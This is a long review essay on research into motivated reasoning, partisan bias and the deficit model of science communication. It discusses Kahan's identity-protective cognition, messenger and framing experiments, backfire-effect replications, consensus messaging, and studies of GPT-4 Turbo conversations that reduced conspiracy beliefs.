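A defender of Kahan can accept every step of Anna and Ben's calculation and still ask why they trusted the source so differently. If Ben distrusts climate scientists because his friends do, and because disagreeing would damage those friendships, then loyalty shaped his view of the source before he read the report. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that party could influence prior beliefs indirectly, for example through the news people choose, and that their experiments cannot show where those beliefs came from.

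People may also trust their own side for reasons other than loyalty. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (*Social Epistemology*, 2024) argues that people may believe members of their party because they infer that those members are more likely to be right. If someone agrees with me on every question I can check, it makes sense to take their word on one I can't. This inference can go badly wrong when everyone in the party relies on the same few sources, but people who make it are still trying to reach the truth.

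Researchers can separate loyalty from prior belief by assigning group identities at random, so that members of different groups start with the same knowledge. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) did this in two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham personality test that supposedly matched them with Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

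People more readily accepted statements favorable to their assigned team than statements favorable to the other team. Because people were randomly assigned to teams, the groups could not have differed systematically in what they knew about either country. This is better evidence that identity can cause bias than any comparison of Democrats with Republicans.

It is less clear that participants were biased because they wanted to protect an identity. A participant who has just learned that her personality suits Spain may infer that Spain is admirable, which is poor reasoning but not loyalty. She may also have answered "true" to cheer for her team, as partisans do in surveys that don't pay for accuracy. Members of Team Greece also wouldn't lose friends by praising Spain, so the experiment does not test the social pressure on which Kahan's theory depends. Hubeny and colleagues' results also don't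 settle whether able people are more biased.

A further experiment could address the remaining doubt about trust. Researchers could choose a factual question on which people have no opinion, such as whether an unfamiliar food additive is safe, and tell participants that their party has taken a side. They would tell some that party members had studied the evidence, and others that the party had picked its position for tactical reasons. People who follow their party because they expect it to be right should stop when told the position is tactical, while those who follow it out of loyalty should continue, especially if they expect other members to see their answers. The researchers would also need to ask people beforehand how much they trusted the party on such questions.

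### Motivation to reason without motivated reasoning

The gun control experiment raises a separate problem for Kahan's theory. His definition of motivated reasoning requires people to change the weight they give to evidence. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that people who stop reasoning when a shortcut gives them an answer they like are not changing that weight, so the experiment shows only a motivation to reason.

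The objection is sound as far as the definition goes, and it also affects what the gun control experiment can show. Kahan wanted to distinguish group loyalty from confirmation bias, in which people adjust the weight of evidence to suit what they already believe. If the experiment does not involve adjusting weights at all, he cannot use it to determine whether loyalty or confirmation bias is responsible for the adjustment.

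In the other experiment, people may only have put in more effort when the results were unwelcome. That criticism doesn't apply to the experiment on cognitive reflection, because participants had nothing to calculate when they judged the test. Each side gave the test more credit when the result was welcome, which fits Kahan's definition. But prior belief can explain those ratings just as well, so participants may have weighed the evidence differently for reasons other than group loyalty.

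Even the extra effort might not be politically motivated. An accountant who expects a balance of about £1,000 and gets £10,000 will check the sum again, whether or not she would like the extra money, because a surprising answer is more likely to be a mistake. A person who believes that gun bans reduce crime has the same reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre concede that something motivates people to reason, but the motive could simply be a wish to avoid mistakes.

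### Whether protecting an identity is rational

Kahan calls this kind of identity-protective reasoning "expressively rational", because it protects people's standing in their group and does them almost no harm. He therefore expects attempts to make people more reflective to fail on such topics. In his view, communicators should try to remove the link between the belief and the group. He thinks this happened with smoking after campaigns changed the social meaning of dismissing the health risks.

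Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that the rationality Kahan describes is practical. A belief can be useful to hold even if the evidence doesn't justify it. The Bayesian accounts defend people differently, by arguing that their beliefs may be justified given what they know and whom they trust. Both defences could be true of the same person, but they require different facts. Kahan's depends on the belief's social benefit to the person, so it would hold even if the person had ignored excellent evidence.

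The practical defence also fails on some topics. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre cite Covid-19 vaccines, which many American conservatives came to distrust as part of their political identity. In the inequality given earlier, an accurate belief is worth holding when *pB* is greater than *c*. The chance that one person's belief changes the outcome, *p*, is close to zero for climate policy but not for a vaccine, where *B* may be the person's life. People who refused the vaccine to stay loyal to their group may have lost far more than they gained.

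Such cases show that the bias does not always benefit the individual, but they do not refute Kahan's account of what people do. A habit of siding with one's group may serve a person well on most political questions and badly on a few, and people who have the habit will not necessarily drop it when the stakes rise. The bias can also harm people when their beliefs about climate change guide private decisions. A man who dismisses sea-level forecasts and buys a house on a low-lying coast will keep his friends, but his house will be at risk of flooding.

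## Experiments that change who presents the evidence or what it seems to imply

Researchers can avoid part of the problem of prior beliefs by keeping the evidence the same and changing who presents it or which policy people associate with it. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan blames disputes like the one over climate change on "toxic social meanings" that tie factual beliefs to group identities. If he is right, people should disagree less about the same evidence when accepting it no longer looks like siding with the other group. Participants are randomly assigned to versions, so prior beliefs should be similar across versions and cannot by themselves explain why people disagree more about one version than another.

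Such experiments do not establish why a change works. A trusted presenter may make unwelcome evidence less threatening, or may only make it seem more reliable.

### Judging who is an expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman studied how people decide whom to trust. They asked 1,500 American adults to imagine a friend planning to read a book about climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. Participants saw the author's photograph and credentials, which included posts at leading universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They then read an excerpt in which he took one side or the other, and said whether they considered him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

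Egalitarian communitarians were more than 70 percentage points likelier than hierarchical individualists to consider the author an expert when he called climate change an established danger. When the same man said the evidence was unsettled, hierarchical individualists were more than 50 points likelier to consider him one. People who count only the scientists they agree with as experts will sincerely believe that most experts agree with them.

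This experiment varied the author's conclusion, so prior belief could still explain the result, but it would have to outweigh his impressive credentials. Suppose experts are right about the climate 90% of the time and other authors half the time. Suppose also that a reader is 90% sure that climate change is dangerous, and thinks a professor with his credentials is 95% likely to be an expert. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in his expertise should fall only to 87% if he denies the danger, and rise to 97% if he affirms it. Prior belief could produce much larger differences only if readers thought credentials were a poor guide to expertise on political topics, or if small changes in opinion turned many "yes" answers into "no".

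### Matching arguments with advocates

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) varied who presented the evidence. HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, and American health officials had recommended vaccinating all girls at 11 or 12. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to see more risk in a compulsory programme because it might seem to condone sex and interfere with private decisions.

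In 2007, the researchers asked 1,538 American adults about the HPV vaccine's safety, its benefits and its likely effect on girls' sexual behaviour, and combined the answers into a risk score from 1 to 4. One group read no arguments. Another read an argument for universal vaccination and one against it, both without a named author. A third, much larger group read the same two arguments, each presented with the photograph and book titles of one of four fictional professors. One professor had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *People Before Profit! Fixing Corporate America*. Participants in earlier tests had guessed each professor's values from this information. All four were white men, so differences in race or gender could not affect the comparison.

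The researchers placed participants and professors on a map with the two worldview scales as its axes. They measured how close each participant was to the two professors by calculating

*affinity = distance from the supporter − distance from the opponent*.

A positive affinity score means the participant's values are closer to those of the professor who opposes vaccination. Each additional point of affinity was associated with a risk score 0.19 points higher, after the researchers controlled for the participant's own worldview. The table shows the risk scores predicted by their models.

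| What participants read | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without named authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each side's own advocate makes the argument it tends to favour | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both advocates equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Each side's own advocate makes the argument it tends to reject | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

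The first two rows support the updating claim, since the gap grew by 0.41 points (plus or minus about 0.3) when people read the same arguments. But both groups became more worried about the vaccine; the hierarchical individualists' worry just increased more.

Swapping the advocates reduced the gap from 0.83 to 0.16, which suggests that the messenger matters. But the margin of error on that 0.67 drop is nearly 0.5, so the drop could be as small as 0.2. Only about 86 people saw each of the 12 pairings of professors with arguments, so instead of measuring these gaps separately, the researchers based the last three rows on a single estimate of the effect of affinity, which they assumed was the same for everyone.

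Kahan and colleagues suggest making sure that people with diverse values argue on both sides, rather than arranging for people to argue against their own side, which the public would probably notice and resent. In the table, a mixed set of advocates produces a gap of 0.50, only slightly smaller than the 0.57 for arguments without named authors. This comparison is only approximate, because the researchers tested the named advocates several months after the other versions. It suggests that mixed advocates mainly prevent the extra division that occurs when each side hears its own advocates argue the position it expects.

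The researchers think participants used shared values as a sign of credibility, but acknowledge that the study does not show how or why this happens. People could do this without feeling that their identity is under threat. A parent may reasonably trust an adviser with similar values, particularly when the argument is partly about teenagers' sexual behaviour.

The researchers describe an episode from Texas that also fits this explanation. In 2007 the state's conservative Republican governor, Rick Perry, ordered compulsory HPV vaccination, and commentators took this as a sign that opposition might be weakening. Then the public learned that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his re-election campaign, and the legislature overturned the order. Perry was still a conservative Republican, but people had a new reason to doubt his honesty. Legislators may have had other objections, so the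 case is only suggestive.

The Cultural Cognition Project compares HPV with hepatitis B, another virus that can spread through sex. Most states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their childhood programmes without controversy, and vaccination rates stayed above 90% during the dispute over the HPV vaccine. This shows that a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus need not divide the public. But doctors usually give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies of both sexes, so parents in any group had less reason to connect it with teenage sex.

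### A climate remedy that opponents of regulation might like

A proposed solution can also affect what it means to admit that a problem exists. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this with climate change in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, published in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to offset warming, for example by spraying clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to like it because it relies on human ingenuity rather than limits on industry.

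The researchers recruited 3,000 adults in the United States and England and analysed the answers of 2,829, after removing people who finished implausibly fast. Each participant first read one of three invented news stories. In one, scientists demanded stricter limits on carbon dioxide; in another, the same scientists called for investment in geoengineering; the third was about paying for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same scientific article, which said that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than expected. They rated how convincing it was and said whether its authors were biased, whether its computer models were reliable and whether policymakers should wait for more studies.

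The next table gives the approximate gap in these ratings between people one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales. The gaps are calculated from the published regressions and given in standard deviations of the ratings.

| Participants | Traffic lights | Stricter limits | Geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| England | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both countries | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

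The gap was about 30% smaller after the geoengineering story than after the story about stricter limits, but the researchers found no clear reduction compared with the traffic story. They argue that this matters little, because outside an experiment people usually hear about climate science together with some proposal for dealing with it. Even so, the evidence that the call for stricter limits widened the gap is stronger than the evidence that geoengineering narrowed it. The difference in the gap between England and the United States was much larger than the effect of either story.

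The gap also shrank from both sides. Hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the demand for limits, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. On average, people found the science no more convincing. Kahan and colleagues accept this because they aim to let people consider evidence without hostility, not to make them agree with it. The result is less encouraging for someone who wants the public to accept climate science, because the gap shrank partly through egalitarian communitarians becoming more doubtful.

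People's broader beliefs about the climate changed even less. Those who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than those who read about traffic lights (by 0.13 standard deviations), so the story did not make them complacent, as some researchers had feared it might. But the gap in concern between the two cultural groups did not change significantly.

Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* objects that the geoengineering story was misleading. The story described geoengineering as a way to "spare consumers and businesses from the heavy economic costs" of regulation and left out doubts about whether the technology would work. Yet the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that capturing carbon dioxide from the air would cost $400 to $1,000 a tonne. Some forms of geoengineering would also need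 international regulation, which hierarchical individualists might dislike as much as limits on emissions. In a poll that Skeptical Science cites, a large majority of people who denied that the planet was warming thought that adding materials to the atmosphere would do more harm than good.

The objection limits the study's practical use and makes its result harder to interpret. The remedies in the stories differed in cost as well as cultural meaning, and people may be more willing to admit a problem that seems cheap to solve. The other story called for reducing carbon dioxide to 175 parts per million, probably because of a typing error. That is far below the pre-industrial level, so some readers may have concluded that the scientists were extremists and trusted the next piece of climate science less.

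### Messengers from the reader's own party

Other researchers have used real political parties instead of cultural types. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change*, found that Republicans who spoke against their party's usual position were the most persuasive source of corrections about the scientific consensus. Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Elite Party Cues Increase Vaccination Intentions among Republicans*, studied 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw prominent Republicans endorse the COVID-19 vaccine reported vaccination intentions 7% higher than those who saw Democrats endorse it, and 5.7% higher than those who saw neither.

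People might be persuaded by members of their own party because listening to them is socially safe, but a statement can also be better evidence when it is unexpected from that speaker. Suppose a voter thinks it 50% likely that humans are the main cause of warming. She expects a Democratic senator to say so with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.80 if it is false, and a Republican senator with probabilities 0.40 and 0.10. By Bayes' rule, hearing it from the Democrat should raise her estimate to 54%, and hearing it from the Republican should raise it to 80%. The calculation is the same whatever the voter's party, so a Democrat with these expectations should also learn more from the Republican. A wish to stay loyal would instead make Republican speakers especially persuasive to Republicans.

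In a field experiment, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues ran online ads for a month, aimed at Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. In *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021), they report that the ads increased Republicans' understanding of the existence, causes and harms of climate change by several percentage points. This shows that some Republicans' beliefs can change, though the gain was small compared with the gap between the parties. The experiment does not show how much the speakers contributed, because both they and the message were chosen to appeal to Republicans.

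### Reducing the threat without changing the messenger

Researchers can use the self-affirmation writing exercises that Sherman and Cohen described to separate the effect of threat from the effect of credibility, because writing about friendship does not make the source of the evidence more trustworthy.

Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tried this with 72 students who strongly supported or opposed capital punishment. Some wrote about experiences involving a trait or value they had earlier rated as important. The others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. To hide the purpose, the researchers described both tasks as memory exercises. Every student then read an invented four-page scientific report that attacked their position.

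Students who had affirmed themselves were more persuaded by the report, and a second experiment gave the same result. In a third experiment, on abortion, students who had affirmed themselves were more critical of a debater who shared their view and less confident in their own position. The third result fits a reduction in bias better than a general readiness to agree, which could also explain the first two results.

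Later support was less convincing. Three experiments on President Obama's approval ratings, with 115, 159 and 224 participants, produced *p*-values of 0.050, 0.047 and 0.043 for the key interactions. If the effect were strong, at least one of these values would probably be much lower. Each interaction also involved a different combination of conditions, so none of the experiments directly confirmed another. In a separate study of environmental motives, affirmation moved people with opposing ecological worldviews further apart.

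Eight research teams then pooled 11 experiments on political topics, including unpublished ones to avoid counting only the successes. They tested whether affirmation had a different effect on people who should find the topic threatening. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.006). The only large estimate came from 122 people who saw a graph of global temperatures, and its interval ran from almost zero to twice the estimate. Among more than 20 estimates, chance alone could easily produce one like that.

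The pooled result makes a large, dependable benefit in politics unlikely, but it is a less direct test of how people judge evidence than it appears. In 5 of the 11 experiments, participants received no new information, and researchers measured outcomes such as belief in conspiracy theories or dislike of the other party. Some versions of the exercise may also work better than others. A trial listed on the AEA RCT Registry (2025), a public register of economics experiments, compares 16 versions because results have varied so much between studies.

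These failures count more against the idea that people defend their self-image than against Kahan's argument about social standing. An oil worker who has just written about his sense of humour may feel better about himself, but his colleagues will still shun him if he says climate change worries him. To test Kahan's argument, researchers would have to change what people expect their friends to think of them while keeping the evidence and its source the same.

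## What happens when people are given evidence

The best-known support for the updating claim is the capital punishment experiment described earlier. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half of whom firmly supported the death penalty and half of whom firmly opposed it. After reading the two conflicting studies, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more than before, and opponents said they opposed it more.

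For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result, then read about the method, some criticisms and the replies to them. After each step, they rated how much their views had changed, from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that the two sides did not move in opposite directions after seeing only a result. The table shows the students' reported change in belief that the death penalty deters murder, using figures from the paper's online appendix.

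| What students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only, study finding deterrence | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Result only, study finding no deterrence | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Full account, study finding deterrence | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Full account, study finding no deterrence | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Both groups moved towards the evidence when they saw only the results, although each moved further when the result suited it. Students did not say that an unwelcome study had strengthened their original view until they had read the full accounts. These accounts gave them criticisms of the study they disliked and replies to defend the one they liked.

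### Asking people whether they have changed

The students reported how their own views had changed, and such reports can differ from the actual change. Suppose a student rates her support for the death penalty at 6 out of 7, reads both studies, says she now favours it somewhat more, and then rates her support at 6 again. Her report suggests that she has become more extreme, but her rating has not changed. People may not remember exactly what they thought before reading, and some may treat a question about change as another chance to say which side they are on.

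In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to test how general the 1979 result was. Participants were substantially biased in judging essays on two controversial issues, and this bias was correlated with the attitude change they reported. By their own reports, the two sides also moved apart on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's ratings before and after the evidence has found the two sides moving apart.

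Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, noticed that researchers were using "polarisation" both for moving from a moderate view to an extreme one and for moving from a neutral view to a moderate one. They count only the first as genuine polarisation, and they found that it happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often. They also argue that people in these experiments change their views mainly because they think about the topic, whatever the evidence says.

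If thinking alone can change people's views, researchers need both before-and-after ratings and a comparison group that thinks about the topic without receiving the same evidence. Lord and colleagues had no such group, because every student read one study on each side.

### Varying the evidence at random

Guess and Coppock made the missing comparison. They adapted the 1979 materials and recruited online volunteers with clear views on capital punishment. The 686 participants, a count given in the *Errata* to the published article, each read two reports. Each report found that the death penalty reduces crime, found that it increases crime, or was inconclusive. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how certain they were that the death penalty reduces crime. The next table shows the ratings predicted by the published regression model.

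| The two reports | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find that it increases crime | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Both inconclusive | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| One on each side | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Both find that it reduces crime | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Mixed evidence did not measurably widen the gap between supporters and opponents of the death penalty. The gap was 2.6 points both after one report on each side and after two inconclusive reports, with a margin of error of about half a point on the difference between the two gaps. When both reports pointed the same way, both groups followed them. Each group's average was about one point higher after two reports that the death penalty reduces crime than after two reports that it increases crime.

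Guess and Coppock still found the 1979 result when they measured change as Lord and colleagues had, by asking people how their beliefs had changed. Among the 118 people who read one report on each side, supporters said their belief in deterrence had risen by 2.8 points on the 16-point range, and opponents said theirs had fallen by 3.5. These changes were about twice as large as those the Stanford students reported. The original finding therefore replicated, and the disagreement is about whether it shows what Lord and colleagues thought it did.

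Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on two other topics. In one, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Those who watched two videos in favour of an increase wanted a higher minimum wage than those who watched two against it. The difference was about $1.30 an hour among people who had initially wanted a low minimum wage and $3.10 among those who had initially wanted a high one. The other experiment, on gun control, had 2,122 participants from a nationally representative panel and took place less than three weeks after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. An invented study linking stricter gun laws to more gun deaths and injuries reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 points among people who had favoured them. Among opponents of stricter laws, the estimated fall was 2 to 3 points and could have been due to chance.

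Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and the remaining one was close to zero. In the minimum wage and death penalty experiments, the effects were smaller but still present at least ten days later. Most of these questions were about policy opinions, which one might expect to be harder to change than factual beliefs.

In the HPV vaccine experiment described earlier, balanced arguments widened the gap between two cultural groups, although both groups moved in the same direction. Guess and Coppock's results suggest that balanced arguments don't usually widen such gaps.

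### The backfire effect

A stronger version of the updating claim is that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) called this a "backfire effect" in *When Corrections Fail*. Their explanation was that people who argue hard enough against an unwelcome fact may end up with more reasons for their original belief than before.

In a 2005 experiment, 130 students read a mock news article in which President Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some versions added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without this correction agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among everyone else, the figures were 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

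There were only 33 conservatives, so the doubling amounts to about four or five students. The margin of error on the 32-point rise is slightly larger than the rise itself. Nyhan and Reifler had stronger evidence from a regression that used the full five-point agreement scale and all 130 students. In that model, the correction changed agreement by

*0.24 + 0.36 × ideology*,

where ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative). The correction therefore lowered agreement by about 0.8 points among very liberal students and raised it by about 1.3 among very conservative ones.

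A second experiment on the same topic a few months later gave the opposite result. The correction reduced the false belief among conservatives, by about 0.9 points for someone very conservative. Nyhan and Reifler suggested several reasons, including that the war had become less important to conservatives and that the new question was simpler. Any of these could be right, but the first result reversed within a year, so it is weak support for a general rule.

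In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016), Wood and Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing divisive topics where they thought a backfire was most likely. None of the corrections backfired. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 36 topics, only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections improved accuracy among liberals on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%.

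These results are compatible with political bias. In an interview with Poynter (2016), the researchers said that people were especially ready to accept corrections that contradicted the other side. People can therefore favour facts that suit their side without rejecting those that don't. *Identity-protective cognition* in Kahan's sense requires only that people give unwelcome evidence too little weight, so failing to find a backfire effect doesn't refute it.

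Evidence may still backfire in some cases. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites a study in which Republicans supported climate policy less after reading about the health effects of climate change, and another in which information about scientific agreement backfired among strong supporters of free markets. But an effect limited to a few groups and topics cannot explain why false beliefs in general last so long. *Processing political misinformation* reports two further experiments in which people's belief in false political claims stayed below its original level after an explanation, whatever their politics.

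### Why false beliefs last if corrections work

Nyhan no longer thinks that backfire effects explain why false beliefs persist. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he says that they are extremely rare and that journalists and researchers read too much into his 2010 paper. Only two of the five experiments he and Reifler had run showed a backfire effect. He thinks that corrections usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement often fades, and that politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim.

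His clearest example is the myth that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Belief that Obama was born in the country rose after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011. By 2012 it had returned to its previous level, even though nobody had discredited the certificate. People evidently accepted the evidence for a time, so an experiment that measured their beliefs the next day would have shown that the correction worked.

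Many people also never see the correction. Nyhan reports that in the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. In an experiment, everyone in the relevant group receives the evidence, so the results show how evidence can affect people who receive it.

Nyhan also describes how people can accept a fact without changing the opinion it seems to undermine. They may blame someone else for the bad news or decide that the source is not very credible. Partisans who agree that unemployment has risen can still disagree about whether the president caused it. A correction may correct people's factual beliefs while their political disagreement continues, so both opponents and defenders of the deficit model could cite the result.

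Nyhan's account partly supports the deficit model. People often lack accurate information and use it when they get it. But a single lesson or article will not keep them informed if the sources they trust go on telling them something else.

### How individual people change

An average can hide people whose beliefs move against the evidence. If eight people in ten become slightly less certain of their views and two become much more certain, average certainty may barely change. *Contested science* (Said, Fischer and Anders, 2021) therefore looked at how each person's belief moved.

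In one study, 354 American volunteers answered questions, on scales from −8 to 8, about whether human activity is causing temperatures to rise and whether the benefits of nanotechnology outweigh its risks. They then read short summaries of research and answered the same questions again. Two of the climate summaries supported human causation and two rejected it. The eight nanotechnology summaries were also evenly divided. The table shows the percentage of participants whose answers changed in each way.

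| Change after reading | Climate change | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Became more moderate | 41.5 | 33.3 |
| Did not change | 39.0 | 28.2 |
| Became more extreme | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| Switched to an equally strong opposite view | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Started neutral and formed a view | 3.4 | 23.2 |

Again, some people became more extreme, the change Kuhn and Lao regard as genuine polarisation, but few did. On each topic, more than three times as many became more moderate. These comparisons are not quite fair, because someone who starts at 8 cannot become more extreme. There was also no group that answered twice without reading anything, so some of the movement in both directions may just be people giving slightly different answers the second time.

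The study also did not show how two opposing camps respond, because only about 5% of participants began with a strong belief that humans are not causing warming. Most began by believing that humans are causing it, and the average belief in human causation fell from 4.4 to 3.3 because half of the summaries disputed it. Many people accepted that climate scientists might be wrong after reading two short texts that said so. Showing people equal evidence for both sides can make them less accurate when the full evidence favors one side.

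Participants differed in how well they judged their own reading. After each summary, they said which way its evidence pointed and how certain they were, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Someone has good insight on this measure if they are more certain when right than when wrong. A person can misread several summaries and still have good insight if they realise they were guessing.

About 35 of the 195 people with lower insight into their reading of the climate summaries (17.9%) became more extreme, compared with about 7 of the 159 with higher insight (4.4%). Earlier views also had more influence on how people with lower insight read the summaries. For each extra point of prior belief in human causation, they rated the supportive summaries 0.30 points more supportive, compared with 0.07 for people with higher insight. On nanotechnology, people with lower insight were only slightly more likely to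 become more extreme (9.6% against 7.7%), and the difference could be due to chance.

The ability to read the evidence mattered in a similar way. On climate change, 19.4% of people who read the evidence less accurately became more extreme, compared with 9.2% of those who read it more accurately. If people used their skill mainly to defend what they already believed, a larger share of the more accurate readers should have become more extreme. This fits the earlier finding by Fischer, Huff and Said that science literacy did little to widen disagreement between people with opposing views as they updated their beliefs.

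Said and colleagues did not show that better insight prevents people from becoming extreme. They measured insight from only four climate summaries per person, so individual scores are imprecise. People with better insight also tended to read more accurately (a correlation of 0.41), so careful readers might do better on every measure. An experiment that trained some people to notice when they were guessing would give a clearer answer.

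### Messages about scientific agreement

Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so telling them the true figure is one way to test whether missing information matters. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues proposed in *The scientific consensus on climate change as a gateway belief* (2015) that such a message first raises people's estimate of scientific agreement. In their model, people then become more likely to believe that the climate is changing and that humans are responsible, and more worried about it, and these changes increase their support for action.

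In *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion*, Kahan (2017) reanalysed data from a study of a message about scientific agreement on climate change, and disputed that the message had gone on to change people's own views. Those who saw it gave much higher estimates of scientific agreement than the comparison group, but did not differ significantly in their beliefs about the climate or their support for action.

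The dispute turns on how researchers estimate an effect that passes through an intermediate belief. They usually calculate

*indirect effect = a × b*,

where *a* is the message's effect on perceived agreement and *b* is the relationship between perceived agreement and belief in climate change. Random assignment makes *a* a trustworthy estimate of cause and effect, but not *b*. Someone who doubts climate change may assume for that reason that scientists are divided. In that case *a* and *b* could both be large, and so could their product, even if the message had changed nobody's mind about the climate. Comparing the beliefs of people who saw the message with those of people who did not avoids the problem.

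*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 10,527 people. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and others read an unrelated message. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
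| Climate beliefs, smallest effect | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Climate beliefs, largest effect | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | no direct effect | |

An effect of 0.47 would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 68th percentile, while an effect of 0.10 would move them only to the 54th. The message changed people's perceptions of what scientists think much more than it changed their own beliefs. Even if the largest effect on belief came entirely through perceived agreement, a change of one standard deviation in perceived agreement would change belief by only about a fifth of a standard deviation (0.10 / 0.47 = 0.21).

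These figures partly support both sides of the dispute. Van der Linden and his colleagues were right that the message can change beliefs about the climate as well as estimates of scientific agreement, and an experiment much smaller than the 27-country test could easily miss effects of 0.06 to 0.10. Kahan was right that the change is small, and the test found no direct effect on support for action. Većkalov and colleagues also tried a longer message, which added that 88% of surveyed experts consider climate change a crisis, but it worked no better.

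The message did more to correct the estimates of the people one might expect to reject it, those on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists. They had underestimated scientific agreement more to begin with, so they had more to learn. The researchers had instead predicted that people with more trust would respond more. Estimates converged, as the deficit model predicts. But these were estimates of what scientists believe, and their convergence does not show that left and right came any closer on whether humans are warming the planet.

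Other evidence on political differences is less consistent. Većkalov and colleagues cite studies in which consensus messages affected conservatives less than others, more than others or about equally, and one in which the messages backfired. The most recent meta-analyses found no difference by ideology. Većkalov and colleagues' own participants were online volunteers, 68% of whom had a university degree, so the size of the effect could differ in the wider public.

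In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree and others read that 63% do. The study included similar statements about genetically modified food. Comparing a high figure with a low one tests whether people respond to the number itself, since a message tested without that comparison might work only because it reminds people of climate change.

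### Arguments tailored by AI

A chatbot can respond to a person's particular reasons for doubt, whereas a statement about scientific agreement gives everyone the same fact. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this approach with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described in their own words the theory and the evidence that convinced them. They then had a three-round written conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory using facts chosen to answer that evidence. A comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

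The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A 20% reduction would take someone from 80% sure of a theory to 64%, so most people still believed to some degree, but about a quarter of participants stopped leaning towards their theory. The effect also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence cannot change beliefs people have reason to protect.

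In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the instructions they gave the model, and found that the conversations lost their effect when it could not use facts and evidence. The model therefore seems to have persuaded people mostly through the content of its arguments, rather than by being patient and polite. This is good evidence that some people hold false beliefs partly because nobody has given them a detailed answer to their reasons, in line with the deficit model.

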